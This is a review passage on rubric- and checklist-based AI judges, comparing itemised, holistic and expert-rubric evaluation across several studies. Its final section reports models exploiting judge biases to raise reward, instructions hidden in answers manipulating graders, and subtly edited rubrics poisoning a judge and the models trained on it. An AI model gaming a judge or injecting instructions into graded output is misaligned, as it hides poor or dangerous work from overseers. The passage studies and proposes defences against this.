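The judges that were worst at direct scoring gained most, and the best one gained nothing. Averaging may account for some of the improvement, because the average of two noisy scores is usually more accurate than a single score. We don't know how well the average of two direct scores would have done, because He and colleagues compared DualJudge with a single direct score. But averaging can't fully explain the improvement in gpt-oss-20b, which reached 75.4% with one version of the itemised score alone. Weighted scores are also less likely to tie than whole numbers from 1 to 10, which may have helped.

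Itemised judging helped weak judges in one experiment and hurt them in the other, perhaps partly because the two systems use different weights. SESSE counts every vote equally, so votes on several minor questions can outweigh the vote on the decisive one, while DualJudge can give correctness most of the weight. The systems also used different models and pairs, so this explanation is only plausible. Neither experiment gives developers with a strong judge much reason to expect an itemised score to improve accuracy.

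### Listing what is there or what should be

A judge can also break an answer into separate claims and check each one. This works well for catching false statements, but it can miss omissions. For example, a reference answer might give the dates when Congress passed the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution and when the states ratified it. If an answer gives only the ratification date, December 6, 1865, a judge that checks each claim will find that the single claim is true and may approve the answer without noticing the missing date.

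*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared this method with two others. One was a holistic judge that gave a single verdict using a short rubric that mentioned correctness and completeness. The other listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the answer covered each one. The judges labeled answers as supported, partially supported or unsupported. The table shows their accuracy on 400 answers, half of which left out part of the reference.

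| Judge | Checks each claim in the answer | One verdict with a rubric | Checks each claim in the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

The holistic judge did better than the one that itemised the answer, and used fewer tokens. The judge that itemised the answer still did worse in a smaller test with different wording that explicitly told it to consider completeness. The judge that itemised the reference was the most accurate by far. On another set of questions, where the bad answers were common misconceptions, checking each claim in the answer worked at least as well as the holistic rubric for every model.

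This is good evidence that a judge should go item by item through whatever would reveal the fault. But the test unusually favoured checking the reference. Zhang made the incomplete answers from half of the reference's contents, so that method performs almost exactly the check that defined the right label. When Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand, nine of those labelled incomplete seemed acceptable. Under these looser labels, checking the answer's claims was the most accurate method and checking the reference was the least accurate, although the gaps were only a few answers. The reference method also marked most full answers written by other models as incomplete.

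Before choosing a method, developers therefore have to decide how complete an answer needs to be, since a user who asks for one date may not want two. If there is no reference answer, somebody also has to write down what a good answer should contain.

### Questions written by experts and by models

Models can write a rubric in seconds, but they tend to miss requirements that the user didn't state. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what 120,000 would amount to in savings after 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that invented a rate of 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed.

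RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers. Human annotators wrote two independent versions of a rubric for each task without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged them. The researchers compared how often AI judges picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had written, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
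| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges were over 20 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers chose difficult pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or sounded more confident. That is also why some judges did worse than guessing when they had no rubric.

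GPT-4o-mini's accuracy didn't improve with more model-written rubrics, going from 48.0% with four to 46.8% with 32. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two questions from the human rubric and 85.3% with eight. A developer with little expert time may therefore do better to ask an expert for a few essential questions than to ask a model for a long list.

Model-written checklist questions seem better when the task states its requirements. Furuhashi and colleagues found that more than half of the questions they examined appeared in both the human-written and the GPT-4o-written checklists. Their tasks included instructions that a model can easily turn into questions, such as to write a letter of about 250 words. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026), a study of how to generate better rubrics from similar examples, found that models missed detailed clinical criteria that human authors had included.

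Revising a checklist can help. *Prosa* (2026) describes earlier research in which repeatedly splitting and filtering a model's criteria made judges more accurate. Chen and colleagues' survey reports that Shah and colleagues refined model-written medical rubrics until they ranked answers about as consistently as doctors did, at a thousandth of the cost. But in another case in the survey, carelessly generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%, so developers should compare a judge's accuracy with and without any new rubric.

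A judge can answer a checklist question correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. In one RubricBench case, the human rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one response lacked it, but chose that response anyway because it explained the problem better. Software that takes the judge's checklist answers and rejects any response that fails a requirement would prevent this kind of mistake.

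Expert rubrics can also measure the wrong things. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to three levels of quality. They scored some answers with expert-written rubrics and compared others in pairs without a rubric. The lawyers picked the answer of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, but their rubric scores ranked it higher only 54.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Comparisons also took less than half as long. All eight AI judges in the study did better with comparisons too.

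The lawyers compared two answers when judging holistically but scored answers separately with the rubric, so this result doesn't show that holistic judgment beats rubrics in general. The better answers were also usually longer. In a follow-up that reversed which answer was longer, Yang and colleagues estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. Without that share, the comparisons would have been right about 56% of the time, close to the rubric's figure. Some of the extra length may have been useful detail, though, so subtracting the whole share could understate the comparisons' accuracy. On about three-quarters of the rubric items, answers of different quality got the same points, which suggests that many items were too easy, too hard or irrelevant to the differences between the answers.

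### When the human raters are wrong

Many of these studies treat human ratings as the ground truth. If raters make mistakes, a more accurate judge can agree with them less often than a less accurate one. Suppose raters are right in 80% of yes-or-no cases. One judge is right in 90%, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. It agrees with them in 74% of cases, when both are right (0.9 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2). A second judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the raters is right in only 80% of cases but agrees with them every time.

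Furuhashi and colleagues removed checklist questions one at a time. In checklists that had reduced the AI judge's agreement with human raters, removing a question improved agreement about 40% of the time, usually only slightly. But when they read a sample of the questions whose removal had helped, they considered more than 85% usable, and most of these matched questions that people had written for the same tasks. The raters may have ignored sensible criteria or applied them inconsistently. A developer who deletes every question that lowers agreement could end up with a checklist that reproduces the raters' oversights.

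People and AI judges may also use a scale differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges with human labels on 5,003 decisions. On essays by people learning English, three AI judges gave exactly the same level as the human raters only 14% to 30% of the time, while individual raters matched the average of their colleagues 51% of the time. The AI judges tended to be stricter, possibly because the raters followed a convention that wasn't written in the rubric. On another set, the same AI judges matched 39% to 55% of the human ratings, while giving every reply the same rating matched 60%.

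Agreement among AI judges does not prove accuracy either. For criteria with several levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with people. The researchers also tested two "decision models", which choose an answer and state a probability without writing any reasoning. When one of these models was confidently wrong, the ordinary AI judges made the same mistake 96% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the other model. Independent mistakes would have matched about half the time. Judges on a panel would therefore miss many of the same faults. Asking about one criterion at a time instead of showing the whole rubric did not solve this.

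When people and AI judges disagree, the people may still be wrong in some cases. Researchers could check by having experts re-examine those disagreements, along with a sample of cases where the two agree. Tests with provably correct answers, like those used for DualJudge, avoid much of this problem but cover fewer kinds of work.

### Rewards for passing the checklist

Developers also use an AI judge's rubric scores as rewards in training. This lets them train models on tasks such as medical advice, where software can't check answers the way it can in arithmetic.

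Reported results favor checklists and rubrics. According to Yang and colleagues, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) found that models followed instructions better when trained on checklists than when trained on rewards learned from people's preferences. Yang and colleagues also cite Gunjal and colleagues (2026), who found that rubric rewards worked better in medicine and science than having a judge give each answer an overall grade. According to Chen and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2026) improved a model that works with images by using rubrics to select its training examples, while selecting them by outcome alone made the model worse.

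These gains don't guarantee that every rubric item improves with the score. Suppose a model writes eight answers to the bleach question and none warns about the gas. Many training methods reward an answer for scoring above its group's average. Since all eight answers fail the decisive item, they differ only in politeness, length and style, so the model can learn only about those qualities. Its average score could rise from 0.4 to 0.8 while every answer remains dangerous.

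A veto would give all eight answers zero, which is fairer but leaves the model with nothing to learn from. Unequal weights help once at least one answer includes the warning, because equal weights could still favour a polite but dangerous answer. Developers may therefore want unequal weights during training and a veto when deciding whether to release the model.

Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which progress on easy criteria hid continuing failures on hard ones. Rubrics also become less informative as a model improves, because a question that every answer passes doesn't distinguish good answers from excellent ones. Some developers respond by changing the rubric during training. The system DR Tulu, for example, adds questions about newly discovered knowledge and penalties for new tricks that raise the score without improving the research.

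Models can exploit the judge as well as the rubric. In an experiment called CHERRL, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges known biases, then trained models on their scores. Chen and colleagues report that the models discovered and exploited the biases, and that the experiment could identify when this began. This is clear evidence that a model can raise its score without doing better work, although planted biases may be easier to exploit than natural ones. Judges also have natural weaknesses. Across the rubric-based graders reviewed in *SoK*, instructions hidden in an answer manipulated the grade in 56.9% of attacks on average.

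Someone can attack an AI judge through its rubric. Ding and colleagues (2026) made small, harmless-looking edits to a rubric that reduced the judge's accuracy by up to 27.9% in the area they targeted, but barely changed its results on standard tests. Models trained on that judge's preferences learned the bias, and correcting the rubric afterwards would not remove it from them.

A developer can check whether a model is gaming the rubric by keeping some questions, and preferably a different judge, out of training. If scores rise on the training rubric but stay flat on the hidden questions, the model has probably learned to pass the rubric rather than do the task better. The hidden questions need to cover the decisive faults, and experts should still read some of the highest-scoring answers, since two AI judges can easily miss the same faults.
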